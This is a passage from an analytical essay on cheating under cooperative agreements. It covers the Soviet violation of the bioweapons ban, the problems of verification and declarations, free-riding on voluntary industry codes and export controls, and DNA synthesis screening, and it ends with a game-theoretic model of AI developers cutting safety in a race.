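The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. By August 1971, it and the United States had agreed on a draft treaty banning them. At the end of that year, a few months before the signing, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme. A decree in 1973 created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation whose plants also made medicines and veterinary products. The Soviet Union was violating the treaty when it took effect in 1975, although it was one of the three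 governments responsible for keeping the official text.

According to Smithson (2025) in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, the expanded programme had 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 employees. Its scientists used genetic engineering to make plague and anthrax resistant to antibiotics. Leitenberg says at least seven or eight plants were ready to start making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if the government expected a major war.

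Most of the staff knew little about the programme as a whole. Smithson, who interviewed more than a hundred of the scientists, describes recruits who thought they were studying how viruses or bacteria cause disease. At the second level of clearance, they were told that they were helping to defend the country against an aggressive American programme. They did not learn that the work was offensive until they reached the third level.

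Foreign governments had hints of the Soviet programme for decades. By the 1960s, American analysts were suspicious of a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk after workers failed to replace a filter, and dozens of people downwind died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In a booklet, American intelligence correctly identified the plant as the source but supposed that an explosion had released 10 kilograms of anthrax, about a hundred times the amount in Smithson's account. Doug MacEachin, the CIA's arms control chief, said that American estimates of the programme in the 1980s "never had a whole lot of credibility" because they too often went beyond the evidence.

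Much better evidence came from people who had worked in the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989, and Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, defected to the United States in 1992. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, credits the defections of 1989 and 1992 with revealing the programme's full size.

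The Soviet government did not stop at once when it was found out. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed it as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents show he knew about it. Britain and the United States needed his cooperation on German reunification and arms control, which may have limited what they were willing to threaten. Smithson thinks they never applied enough political or economic pressure.

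President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and promised to end it. Russia then agreed to open its military biological facilities, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. Three military laboratories remained closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014. The US State Department said in 2021 that Russia still had an offensive programme.

For a state as powerful as the Soviet Union, *s* in the formula was low even when *p* finally rose. The Soviet government faced private complaints, but no sanctions comparable to those imposed for other violations of international law. The United States did not resume its own programme in response.

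### Whether the ban raised the incentive

The Soviet programme began more than forty years before the treaty opened for signature, so the ban can't have caused it. The leadership had also approved the programme's expansion before the Soviet Union signed the treaty, so signing didn't cause that either.

But the order of events doesn't exclude the possibility that Soviet leaders expanded the programme because they expected to be the only major power with one. By the end of 1971, they knew that the United States had begun destroying its weapons and that the coming treaty would have no inspectors. Yuri Kalinin, Biopreparat's director, said that Moscow saw germ weapons as a surprise advantage that cost "pennies on the dollar" compared with other weapons. That advantage would be greater against an enemy that trusted the treaty.

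Smithson's account of the decision gives more weight to science, and the reasons it describes would have applied without a treaty. As Soviet nuclear forces grew in the late 1960s, military leaders came to think biological weapons less important. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with good connections in the Kremlin, changed their minds with a paper that urged them to use the latest biotechnology for weapons. Trofim Lysenko, a biologist who rejected genetics, had held back Soviet life sciences for decades, and a military programme could pay for scientists to catch up.

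It is also unclear how much the Soviet Union could gain from American disarmament in particular. Leitenberg says that Soviet aircraft could not deliver biological weapons to the continental United States, apart from Alaska, so the likely targets were in Europe and China. Smithson, relying partly on Alibek, describes plans to load smallpox and plague onto long-range missiles. However, according to the 2012 history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, summarised in FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, nobody ever completed a system for delivering germs by such a missile. Even without biological weapons, the United States could have answered a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

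Cross and Klotz say that most countries that sought biological weapons wanted them to retaliate in kind. Such a country needs them less each time a rival gives them up, so its *r* is negative. Only a state that hopes to use the weapons first, or to threaten others with them, gains from being one of the few that have them.

There is little evidence that defences lapsed either. The treaty allows defensive research, and the United States continued it. Soviet scientists spent years working to defeat vaccines and antibiotics, which suggests that they expected Western medicine to be prepared.

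On balance, the treaty does not seem to have reduced the Soviet incentive to defect. This judgment is tentative because it depends on the motives of a few leaders in 1971. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote some 900 pages on the programme and still couldn't establish why the Soviet Union wanted these weapons or whom it meant to use them against.

The treaty probably made the programme harder to run. Biopreparat needed a plausible civilian purpose, and scientists couldn't discuss their work with colleagues in neighbouring laboratories, which must have slowed them down. But Soviet military research was secretive anyway, so the ban caused only part of this difficulty.

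### The dispute over American disinformation

Soviet leaders may also have thought that the Americans were cheating, and the United States had given them some reason to think so. From 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed false information to Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement in 1969, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. According to Leitenberg, the CIA and the National Security Council learned of the deception only in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year.

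Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the deception "a horrendous mistake" in their 2012 book. According to FAS, they thought it might have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended, and that this belief gave impetus to the Soviet programme. In his testimony two years later, Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He had interviewed former officials from the Politburo staff and the foreign ministry, as well as senior scientists from the programme. He also noted that there was no mention of the deception in the Central Committee documents available to him.

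The documents are weak evidence on this point because they date from 1986 to 1992, at least fourteen years after the decision. The interviews are better evidence, though they depended on what people knew and remembered about events long past. The two conclusions can both be true, since false reports could have strengthened a belief without changing what the leadership did.

A state that breaks a rule out of fear needs a different remedy from one that breaks it for advantage. If Soviet leaders believed that the United States was cheating, they were in something like the assurance game, and they might have stopped if shown proof of American compliance. If they expanded their programme knowing that the United States had disarmed, such proof would only have confirmed their advantage.

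Soviet officials told their scientists that the work was a response to an American programme, but this isn't conclusive, because the Soviet government had been making up accusations of American germ warfare since 1949. Soviet intelligence never found a site where the supposed American programme could have been operating after 1971. Inspections would have been the obvious way to look for one, yet the Soviet Union agreed to a treaty without them. It may have feared American cheating, but it evidently cared more about its own secrecy.

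### Why illegal work looks like legal work

Fermenters that grow anthrax can also make vaccines, beer or yoghurt. Biological production plants have few distinctive external features, so satellite photographs are of limited use in finding the illegal ones. The Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan had ten fermenters, each four storeys high, and could make 300 tonnes of anthrax in ten months. Smithson says that its storage bunkers were recognisable from above but that the other buildings gave no sign of what was inside.

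Inspecting a plant from the inside helps less than one might expect. At Al Hakam, Iraq's main germ-weapons plant, workers made a biological pesticide in the early 1990s as cover. The pesticide was a harmless relative of anthrax, and making it taught them how to dry bacteria into particles fine enough to inhale. The plant's chief technician said the line could switch to anthrax within a week.

*Bioweapons from Russia* points out that offensive and defensive research often differ mainly in intent. Even states that mean to comply can therefore do things that look like cheating. For example, a laboratory may have to make a dangerous strain to test a vaccine against it. In 2001, *The New York Times* reported on three secret American projects, one of which aimed to build a Soviet-type germ bomb. The American government said the projects were defensive and legal, but some international lawyers thought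 they violated the treaty.

Inspectors can still succeed when they have enough time and power. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission searched Iraq for banned weapons. Iraqi officials hid equipment and documents, and made scientists sign a statement accepting execution if they revealed the programme. The inspectors kept finding things that Iraq's cover stories couldn't explain, and in 1995 they forced Iraq to admit that it had produced germ weapons.

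Smithson takes this as proof that biological inspections can work. It is good evidence, but the conditions were unusual. Iraq's programme had about 500 people, far fewer than the Soviet one. Iraq had also just lost a war, was under sanctions and had to accept inspectors as part of the ceasefire. Few parties to a voluntary agreement would submit to similar terms.

### How wide compliance weakens an alarm

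Even a fairly accurate test can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 180 states accept a ban. A test based on satellite images, purchases and scientific publications catches 80 per cent of violators but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the states that comply.

| | 3 violators | 30 violators |
|---|---|---|
| Violators that the test flags | 2.4 | 24 |
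| Compliant states that it flags | 8.85 | 7.5 |
| All alarms | 11.25 | 31.5 |
| Chance that an alarm is right | 21% | 76% |

With 3 violators, the test flags 80 per cent of them, or 2.4 on average. It also flags 5 per cent of the 177 compliant states, or 8.85. Only 2.4 of the 11.25 alarms are correct, about 21 per cent. With 30 violators, 24 of 31.5 alarms are correct, about 76 per cent. The test is equally accurate in both cases, but an alarm is much less likely to be correct when nearly every state complies.

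A careful government might accuse a state only if an alarm was more likely to be right than wrong. With this test, it would act only if it thought at least 11 of the 180 states were violators. A lone cheat could set off the alarm and still face no response. In the ten-company formula, *p* was fixed, but here the chance that others will detect a breach and believe the result falls as more parties comply. If nobody is confident enough to impose the penalty *s*, it matters little to a cheat.

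Something like this may have helped the Soviet Union. Smithson says that British and American officials had assumed that countries with nuclear weapons would do without biological ones, until Pasechnik's account proved them wrong. Anyone who starts from that assumption will look for an innocent explanation of an anthrax outbreak. But Leitenberg and Zilinskas also call American intelligence on the programme in the 1970s meager and often of dubious value, so officials had reason to doubt the alarms even if they thought violations were common.

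Fewer violators also means fewer alarms. In the example, investigators have about 11 suspects to examine instead of about 32, so with the same budget they can spend nearly three times as much on each. If they apply a second test that is equally accurate and independent of the first, about 81 per cent of the states that fail both will be violators, even with only 3 violators in the world. But violators then have to fail both tests before anyone acts, so 36 per cent of them escape instead of 20 per cent.

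The second test also has to be independent of the first. If a large vaccine plant triggers the first alarm and the second test looks for large vaccine plants, the second adds no information. A useful follow-up usually needs a different kind of evidence, such as a site visit or a defector's account, and the treaty has no inspectors to make visits.

Governments also suspect some states more than others from the start. If a country's history or military plans already suggest a one-in-four chance that it is cheating, the same first alarm raises that chance to 84 per cent. Wide compliance therefore protects cheats that nobody had reason to suspect much more than those with a known past.

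NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) proposes a way to use uncertain evidence without immediately deciding whether a state is guilty. It would sort biological facilities into four risk tiers, from compliant and low-risk to those that suggest deliberate misuse or dangerous misconduct. An ambiguous alarm could then lead to closer scrutiny instead of an accusation, though this would still depend on states giving outsiders access. The approach suits a 21 per cent chance of a weapons programme, which is far too low to justify sanctions but easily high enough to justify more questions.

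### What the annual declarations add

In 1986, the parties agreed to exchange annual reports on subjects such as high-security laboratories, biodefence research, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease. The treaty doesn't require these reports, officially called confidence-building measures, so they are a voluntary norm attached to a binding ban.

Participation has risen. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) records 106 reports in 2023 and 113 in 2024, when about 60 per cent of the parties took part. By 12 September 2025, 57 per cent of parties had submitted 108 reports for that year, and the support unit expected a record.

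The head of the unit, Daniel Feakes, told the working group in August 2025 that the number of parties that had never submitted a report had fallen from 62 in 2020 to 35 (United Nations, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group*, 2025). He said about 65 per cent of the reports submitted in 2025 were available only to other governments. Of roughly 60 national officials who answered a survey at a workshop, only 7 per cent said they regularly read other countries' reports, while 59 per cent said they hardly ever or never did.

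A missing report isn't good evidence of cheating. Feakes said many officials lacked the staff, technical knowledge or legal authority to collect the information, which is the kind of noncompliance Chayes and Chayes would expect. Training seems to have helped, although the figures don't show how much of the increase was due to it.

A submitted report is not good evidence of compliance either, because nobody checks it and a government with a secret programme can leave the programme out. In its 1992 report, Russia admitted past offensive work but claimed that the work had never achieved anything of military significance. *BWC confidence building measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, 2024) lists doubts about completeness and accuracy among the system's main limitations, along with low participation and a lack of analysis.

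The reports could still make cheating riskier if people compared them with other evidence. A laboratory that appears in satellite images or scientific papers but not in its government's report would warrant questions. Someone would have to read the reports, though, and the parties have struggled to agree even on routine business. At their annual meeting in December 2025, they couldn't adopt a programme of work, according to the United Nations' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025).

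### States that did not cheat

If a widely accepted ban made cheating very attractive, more states should have cheated as membership grew. Seth Carus, who studies the history of biological warfare, counted 15 countries with known programmes between 1915 and 2015, four that probably had one and four more that possibly did, according to Cross and Klotz. Only about eight programmes were probably active at any one time, and most were small and lasted a few years.

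As far as anyone has shown, the United States has also kept to its renunciation of biological weapons. By 1990, it knew that the Soviet Union, its main rival, had broken the treaty on an enormous scale. A country following a grim-trigger strategy would have restarted its own programme. The United States didn't, probably because Meselson's reasons for giving up the weapons did not depend on what the Soviet Union did.

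This restraint doesn't prove that the norm was strong. Cross and Klotz think nearly all countries accepted the treaty because they saw little military use for germs, which are slow, unpredictable and dangerous to the side that releases them. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the treaty would then be shallow for most of its members, since it requires them to give up something they didn't want. The United States and Britain both abandoned their programmes before the treaty existed, after studying how useful the weapons were.

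Better technology might make biological weapons more useful, so that states give up more by complying with the treaty. Cross and Carus argued in 2025 that advances in biotechnology do not automatically lead to new national programmes, according to a summary by the Center for Global Security Research (2026). The history partly supports them, because governments also need a reason to want the weapons, but new biotechnology was part of the Soviet Union's reason.

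South Africa came to want biological weapons after first dismissing them. It ratified the treaty in 1975, and in 1977 one of its leading defence scientists reported that biological warfare offered the country no advantage. But after the Soweto uprising of 1976, the apartheid government looked for new ways to fight its opponents. In 1981 it began Project Coast, which supplied poisons and germs to secret military units, mainly for assassinations. These weapons were useful because a death from disease might not look like murder. The number of other states that had given up germ weapons made no difference to this plan, so *r* was close to zero, and the gain came from the government's own circumstances.

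Carus could count only discovered programmes, and information about many of those was sparse. A similar count in 1988, when the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, would have had to rely on the American estimates that MacEachin distrusted.

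## Free-riding on voluntary codes in industry and trade

A company can free-ride on a voluntary industry code openly, by not joining, whereas a government that breaks a weapons ban usually has to hide it. If a code makes people trust chemical companies more, a chemical company that never signed it may also find it easier to open a new plant. Nash, who has compared the environmental codes of American trade associations, points out that firms can get many of the collective benefits of membership, such as the results of lobbying, without joining.

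A company can also join a code without improving its conduct. It then gains the reputation that comes with membership as well as the collective benefits. If it lies about its conduct, this is also covert non-compliance, but it may not have to lie, because many codes require plans, procedures and annual reports, and a company can supply these while polluting as much as before.

As more companies join a code, the few that stay outside become easier to criticise, so open free-riding gets harder. But companies can find it easier to join without following the code, because membership no longer distinguishes careful companies from careless ones.

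### How membership stops being informative

Suppose that an industry has a hundred companies, 40 of them careful and 60 careless, and that customers can see who has joined its code but not who is careful. The careful companies join first. (These numbers are invented.)

| Careful members | Careless members | Chance that a member is careful | Chance that an outsider is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 100% | 14% |
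| 40 | 20 | 67% | 0% |
| 40 | 55 | 42% | 0% |
| 40 | 60 | 40% | no outsiders left |

At first, membership is excellent evidence that a company is careful. By the third row, most members are careless. Careless companies still have a reason to join, because by then everyone knows that non-members are careless. Joining raises a careless company's apparent chance of being careful from zero to about 42 per cent and requires only paperwork.

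The careful companies also have less reason to stay careful as membership grows. Customers judge each member by the average, and one company that stops doing the work lowers that average by about 3 percentage points when there are 30 members, but by only about 1 when there are 95. The company saves the same amount by stopping in either case.

Economists call it adverse selection when poor performers join to disguise themselves, and moral hazard when members shirk because nobody can observe them. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) treats both as obstacles to industry codes, alongside ordinary free-riding. Both depend on customers being unable to see what members do. If an auditor could identify and expel the careless members, the situation in the first row of the table could last no matter how many careful companies joined.

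### Who joined Responsible Care

The best-studied industry code is Responsible Care, which the main American chemical trade association adopted after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Industry polls found that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so even a careful company's reputation suffered from its rivals' accidents. The chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of the programme by 2000, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

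The American association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than a hundred management practices but set no limits on pollution. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, note that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by redesigning a production process or using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and submitted a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had not expelled anyone.

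King and Lenox tested Responsible Care with the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which American factories report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members tended to be large, so they owned about a third of the facilities.

King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because adding up pounds of emissions would have counted a pound of food colouring the same as a pound of war gas. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and measured how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction. This let them compare a large pesticide plant with other large pesticide plants.

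Larger firms were more likely to take part, as were firms that specialised in chemicals and firms whose names or brands business students recognised. These companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But firms that polluted more than similar firms were also more likely to take part, and so were firms in dirtier branches of the industry. They may have wanted help or cover. King and Lenox describe how a code can create a "smoke screen" that makes companies look alike, and can give a member something to point to after an accident.

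King and Lenox found little evidence that later entrants were worse than the founders, although the pattern in the table predicts that they should be. The firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 resembled existing members, and clean firms did not rush to leave. Responsible Care seems to have attracted dirty companies from the beginning, perhaps because many already belonged to the association when it adopted the code.

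### Whether members cleaned up faster

Comparing a code's members with non-members can mislead because companies choose whether to join (self-selection). If dirty companies join because they find it hard to cut pollution, the code may look useless even if it helps them. It may also look effective when it does nothing, if the companies that join were already planning to cut pollution.

King and Lenox first compared companies after adjusting for size, visibility, specialisation and existing emissions, and found that members of the programme improved more slowly than non-members. They then compared each company with itself over time, a method called fixed effects, which removes any difference between companies that stays the same. Members still appeared to improve more slowly, but the estimate was no longer statistically significant. King and Lenox concluded that there was no sign of a benefit,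 but advised caution about claims that the programme did harm.

The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members improved at roughly the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest that campaigners and regulators may have turned their attention to companies outside the programme. If so, non-members were under more pressure than members, and companies could free-ride more easily by joining than by staying out.

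The fixed-effects method can detect an effect of membership only in companies that joined or left during the study, and few did. In a working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticize this limitation and also object to the production figures that King and Lenox used to estimate plant size in earlier years. Factories reported these figures so inconsistently that one whose output fell by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

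*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covers 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. To account for self-selection, it uses instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a company joins but should not otherwise affect pollution at the plant in question. For example, if local officials in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes part of the programme too, but the pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to change the Louisiana plant. If plants like the one in Louisiana pollute differently from similar plants outside the programme, the programme is a plausible cause.

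They found that plants in Responsible Care raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants outside it. Pollution intensity, or pollution relative to plant size, rose by 15.1 per cent. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so a 15.9 per cent increase would cancel nearly four years of that decline.

This is the most worrying result about the programme, but it depends on the assumption about Louisiana. If Dow responded to officials in New Jersey by moving dirty production to Louisiana, the method would wrongly attribute the extra pollution to Responsible Care. If Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up both plants, the method would make the programme look better than it was. The study also used a second set of instruments, including whether a firm had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed.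 Those firms joined for reasons other than the code, but they may differ from other firms in ways that affect pollution.

Both studies found that membership didn't speed up the reduction of toxic emissions. They differ on whether it made matters worse, and the later study is better suited to answering that question. Members may have relaxed their efforts because the programme protected them from criticism, as King and Lenox had feared, but neither study observed managers making that decision.

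The programme seems to have done better on safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years, again using instrumental variables for membership, and concluded that membership reduced accidents. One likely reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment, injures its workers and makes the news, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. A company therefore has its own reasons to use what it learns from other members about preventing explosions. In the ten-company formula, *a* (the cost saved by ignoring the code) is smaller for safety than for pollution and may even be negative.

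### What outside auditors changed

King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance and rely on campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members. The chemical association had by then moved towards third-party checks. It announced in 2002 that independent auditors would have to certify every member. It launched the system in 2005 and gave members until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits.

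In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) examined 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in members' emissions after certification began with the change at non-members' plants over the same years. This difference-in-differences method removes trends that affect both groups, such as new technology. They also used instruments for the decision to join. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions.

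*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect. Accidents are rare, so a modest improvement could be hard to detect. Members may also have made the easiest safety improvements before the auditors arrived.

According to an early draft of the emissions study (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), a company had to show auditors that it had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing progress towards them. The auditors did not check emissions against a limit. Certification therefore raised the chance of catching a company with no system, but did much less to expose one with a good system and high emissions. According to the same draft, laws and regulations covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities by 2002,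 up from 13 per cent in 1988, so the code may not have required much more than the law did by the time the auditors arrived.

These results may not apply to all certification. Two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that also requires outside audits, found that certified facilities cut pollution more than others. Facilities choose whether to seek ISO 14001 certification, whereas the chemical association required every member to be certified. A certificate that only some companies obtain can still set them apart from their competitors, as membership does in the first row of the table.

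### Early and late joiners of the Climate Challenge

In *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009) offer more direct evidence on what happens as a code spreads. They studied the Climate Challenge, a programme that the US Department of Energy and the electricity industry set up in the 1990s to reduce greenhouse gas emissions, partly so that utilities could avoid regulation. Each utility chose its own target for 2000 and reported its progress every year. The government did not penalise utilities that missed their targets, and utilities could leave at any time.

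The sample contained 132 large investor-owned utilities. Sixty-two helped negotiate the rules and joined at or before an official ceremony that Vice President Al Gore attended in March 1995. Twenty-one joined between the end of 1995 and 1998. The other 49 stayed out.

Early joiners tended to belong to the main trade association and to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws. They were also more likely to be among their states' largest electricity sellers, and they had spent more on pollution controls before the programme began. Late joiners had spent less on these controls than either early joiners or utilities that never joined.

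By the time these late joiners signed up, staying out could be embarrassing. Nine months after the ceremony, the non-profit Council on Economic Priorities listed the utility Virginia Power among the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. In October 1996 the Department of Energy announced that participants had already pledged almost half of the cuts the United States had promised internationally. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that a utility joining after that might reasonably have thought the programme would succeed without its help.

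To deal with self-selection, the study first used each utility's circumstances to estimate how likely it was to join early, join late or stay out. It then tested whether these probabilities, rather than the utility's actual choice, predicted its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity. Early joiners had significantly lower emissions than non-participants, while late joiners did not differ significantly from them. When the analysis combined early and late joiners, the programme had no significant effect.

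The reported size of the early joiners' advantage is hard to believe. The model implies that an average utility that joined early would have cut its emissions from 0.69 to 0.204 tons per megawatt-hour by 2000, a fall of about 70 per cent. Few utilities could replace most of their coal plants in five years. The paper gives the reduction as 14.1 per cent for early joiners and 1.6 per cent for all participants, which seem to be yearly averages. The model compares emission rates after the programme had started, so some of the gap may predate it. State politics may also have pushed utilities to cut emissions whether or not they joined.

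The contrast between early and late joiners is more credible than the size of the effect, because it fits what the two groups had previously spent on pollution controls. But it doesn't establish that wide adoption caused the late joiners to do less. The two groups already differed before joining, and the late joiners might have done just as little if they had signed in March 1995. There were also only 21 late joiners. The programme never became nearly universal, since about half of investor-owned utilities joined.

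A voluntary code can weaken as more companies join. If late joiners are worse companies, membership becomes a less reliable sign of good conduct. If companies of every kind try less hard once a programme looks successful, the early joiners may eventually slacken as well. Checking members' conduct would help with both problems. A deadline for joining would exclude latecomers but do nothing about founders who lost interest.

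Early joiners had reasons to tolerate members that did nothing. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that they may have valued a large membership more than a sincere one, since the programme was meant to show that the whole industry could act without being forced. A founder that left in protest would also have drawn attention to itself and to the programme's failure.

### The Australia Group and the no-undercut rule

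Free-riding works differently when following a rule means turning down customers. A utility can cut its emissions without losing customers to a rival, but a company that refuses to sell a dangerous chemical may lose the buyer to a rival that supplies it anyway.

Governments met this problem during the Iran-Iraq war, when it emerged that Iraq had bought many of the ingredients for its chemical weapons through ordinary trade. In 1985 Australia brought together fifteen countries to coordinate their export controls. This became the Australia Group, which now has 42 countries and the European Union as members. Members agree on lists of chemicals, germs, toxins and equipment that could be used to make weapons, and each government requires its exporters to get a licence for them. The group has no treaty and its arrangement does not legally bind governments, but the licensing laws bind companies.

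Under the group's no-undercut rule, a government that refuses a licence informs the other members. If another member is asked to approve essentially the same sale to the same buyer, it should first consult the government that refused. It may still approve the sale afterwards, but the rule prevents it from taking the business unknowingly or without having to explain itself.

Suppose two governments each have a company that could sell a fermenter to a suspicious buyer. The sale is worth 10 to the seller's country, but each country expects to suffer harm worth 15 if the buyer gets the machine. If the other government will refuse, selling is worth 10 − 15 = −5 and refusing is worth 0, so it is better to refuse. If the other government will approve the sale, refusing is worth −15, because the buyer gets the machine anyway and the other country gets the money, so it is better to sell first, at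 −5. This is an assurance game, and the no-undercut rule assures each government that the other won't approve a sale it has refused.

The rule is harder to sustain if the governments disagree about the danger. If the second government puts the harm to itself at only 6, it gains 4 by selling after the first has refused, and must give up that profit to follow the rule. It may do so because it wants others to respect its own refusals later, as in a repeated game, but nothing compels it to.

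No such arrangement binds a supplier outside the group. If the outsider expects little harm from the sale, it can take the whole order, and both members suffer the full 15 despite having refused. The outsider may gain more as the group grows, because a buyer with fewer places to go will pay more. Each new member therefore removes one potential undercutter but makes undercutting more profitable for the suppliers still outside, as in Schelling's whaling example. China and Russia, which both have large chemical industries, are not members.

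Outsiders don't necessarily sell whatever members refuse, because some control similar goods under their own laws and all but a few states have accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention. A buyer who turns to an outsider may also have to accept worse equipment or wait longer for it. But the rule's effect is hard to measure, because governments seldom publish individual refusals and outsiders have no reason to announce sales that members refused.

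The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime have comparable no-undercut rules. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and related technology, asks for less. Its members tell one another when they approve a sale that another member has recently refused, but they don't have to consult first, so the government that refused the sale learns of the approval only after the licence has been issued.

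### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order face the same problem as the Australia Group but have no equivalent rule. Researchers send them a genetic sequence and receive the DNA, which they use to develop medicines, crops and tests. A few sequences could help someone make a dangerous virus or toxin, so many of the companies compare each order with a database of such sequences and check who the customer is. This screening is voluntary in most of the world.

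Running the comparison is cheap. It costs more to have a trained biologist decide whether a flagged order is dangerous, or to have staff confirm that a customer works at a real laboratory. Nearly all flagged orders come from legitimate researchers, who may resent the delay. As DNA gets cheaper to make, these checks take up a larger share of the price. Non-profit organisations such as SecureDNA and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science offer free screening tools, which reduce *a*, the cost a provider saves by not screening, but can't remove the cost of losing a customer.

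A provider that turns down an order loses the sale, and the customer can try another company. That company may not know about the refusal, since providers have no general duty to tell one another and customers expect them to keep orders confidential. A provider that doesn't screen can also attract honest customers who want faster service. It benefits from the public's trust in the industry while its competitors pay for the checks that support that trust.

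In 2009 several leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common screening protocol. The consortium has estimated that its members have about 80 per cent of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. The estimate comes from the industry itself and has circulated for years while the market has changed. It also measures how much DNA members could make, not how much protection they provide. A person with bad intentions needs only one willing seller, so the remaining fifth of the market matters much more here than in the Climate Challenge, where covering 80 per cent of emissions would deal with most of the pollution.

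The United States has tried to change the incentives by regulating buyers. A 2024 White House framework told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from providers that declared they screened their orders. A provider that skipped screening to attract customers who wanted faster delivery would then lose federally funded ones, even though no law required it to screen. However, the rule relied on providers' own declarations and didn't cover private buyers.

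In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, kept the idea of a condition on federal funding but called for enforcement instead of voluntary declarations. It also proposed a way for providers to share information about suspicious customers. That could partly substitute for the no-undercut rule, because a second provider would at least know it had reason to look closely. A Senate bill that Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in early 2026, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would go further by having the Commerce Department require providers to screen.

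Britain's October 2024 screening guidance for providers and their customers is voluntary. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a legal duty to screen as part of its draft Biotech Act, which needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. This duty could also apply to foreign companies selling to European customers, so a provider would have to give up a large market to avoid screening. It would have less influence over providers that sell only in countries without such a law.

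## Competitive neglect: cutting safety because rivals might

A DNA provider may skip screening to free-ride on its competitors' caution, or because it fears they will skip it first. The second motive is competitive neglect, and it can affect even a company that wants the rule to succeed.

The two motives would lead to different behavior if a company were sure that all its rivals would keep the rule. A free-rider would still break it, whereas a company that cuts safety only out of fear would keep it. Good evidence that rivals are keeping the rule could reassure the fearful company, but only a penalty would deter the free-rider. Many companies probably have both motives, and one that hopes to exploit its rivals' caution has an incentive to claim that it is only afraid.

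### A race between two developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race to dominate a field of AI. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost *c* and keep its speed at 1, or ignores them, which costs nothing and raises its speed to *s*. (Here *s* is a speed, not the penalty in the ten-company formula.) Two developers divide a market worth *b* per round in proportion to their speeds. If *b* is 4, *c* is 1, *s* is 1.5 and nobody detects unsafe work, a developer earns the following in each round.

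| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | *b*/2 − *c* = 1 | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* = 0.6 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | *sb*/(*s* + 1) = 2.4 | *b*/2 = 2 |

A developer gains 1.4 by cutting safety, whatever its rival does. Other values of *b*, *c* and *s* change the size of this gain, but it is always the same in both columns. The market has a fixed size, so a fast developer takes the same share from a safe rival as a safe developer loses to a fast one. If this were the whole race, a rival's caution would not change a developer's incentive to cut safety. Both developers would also earn more if both were unsafe than if both were safe, since nothing can go wrong yet.

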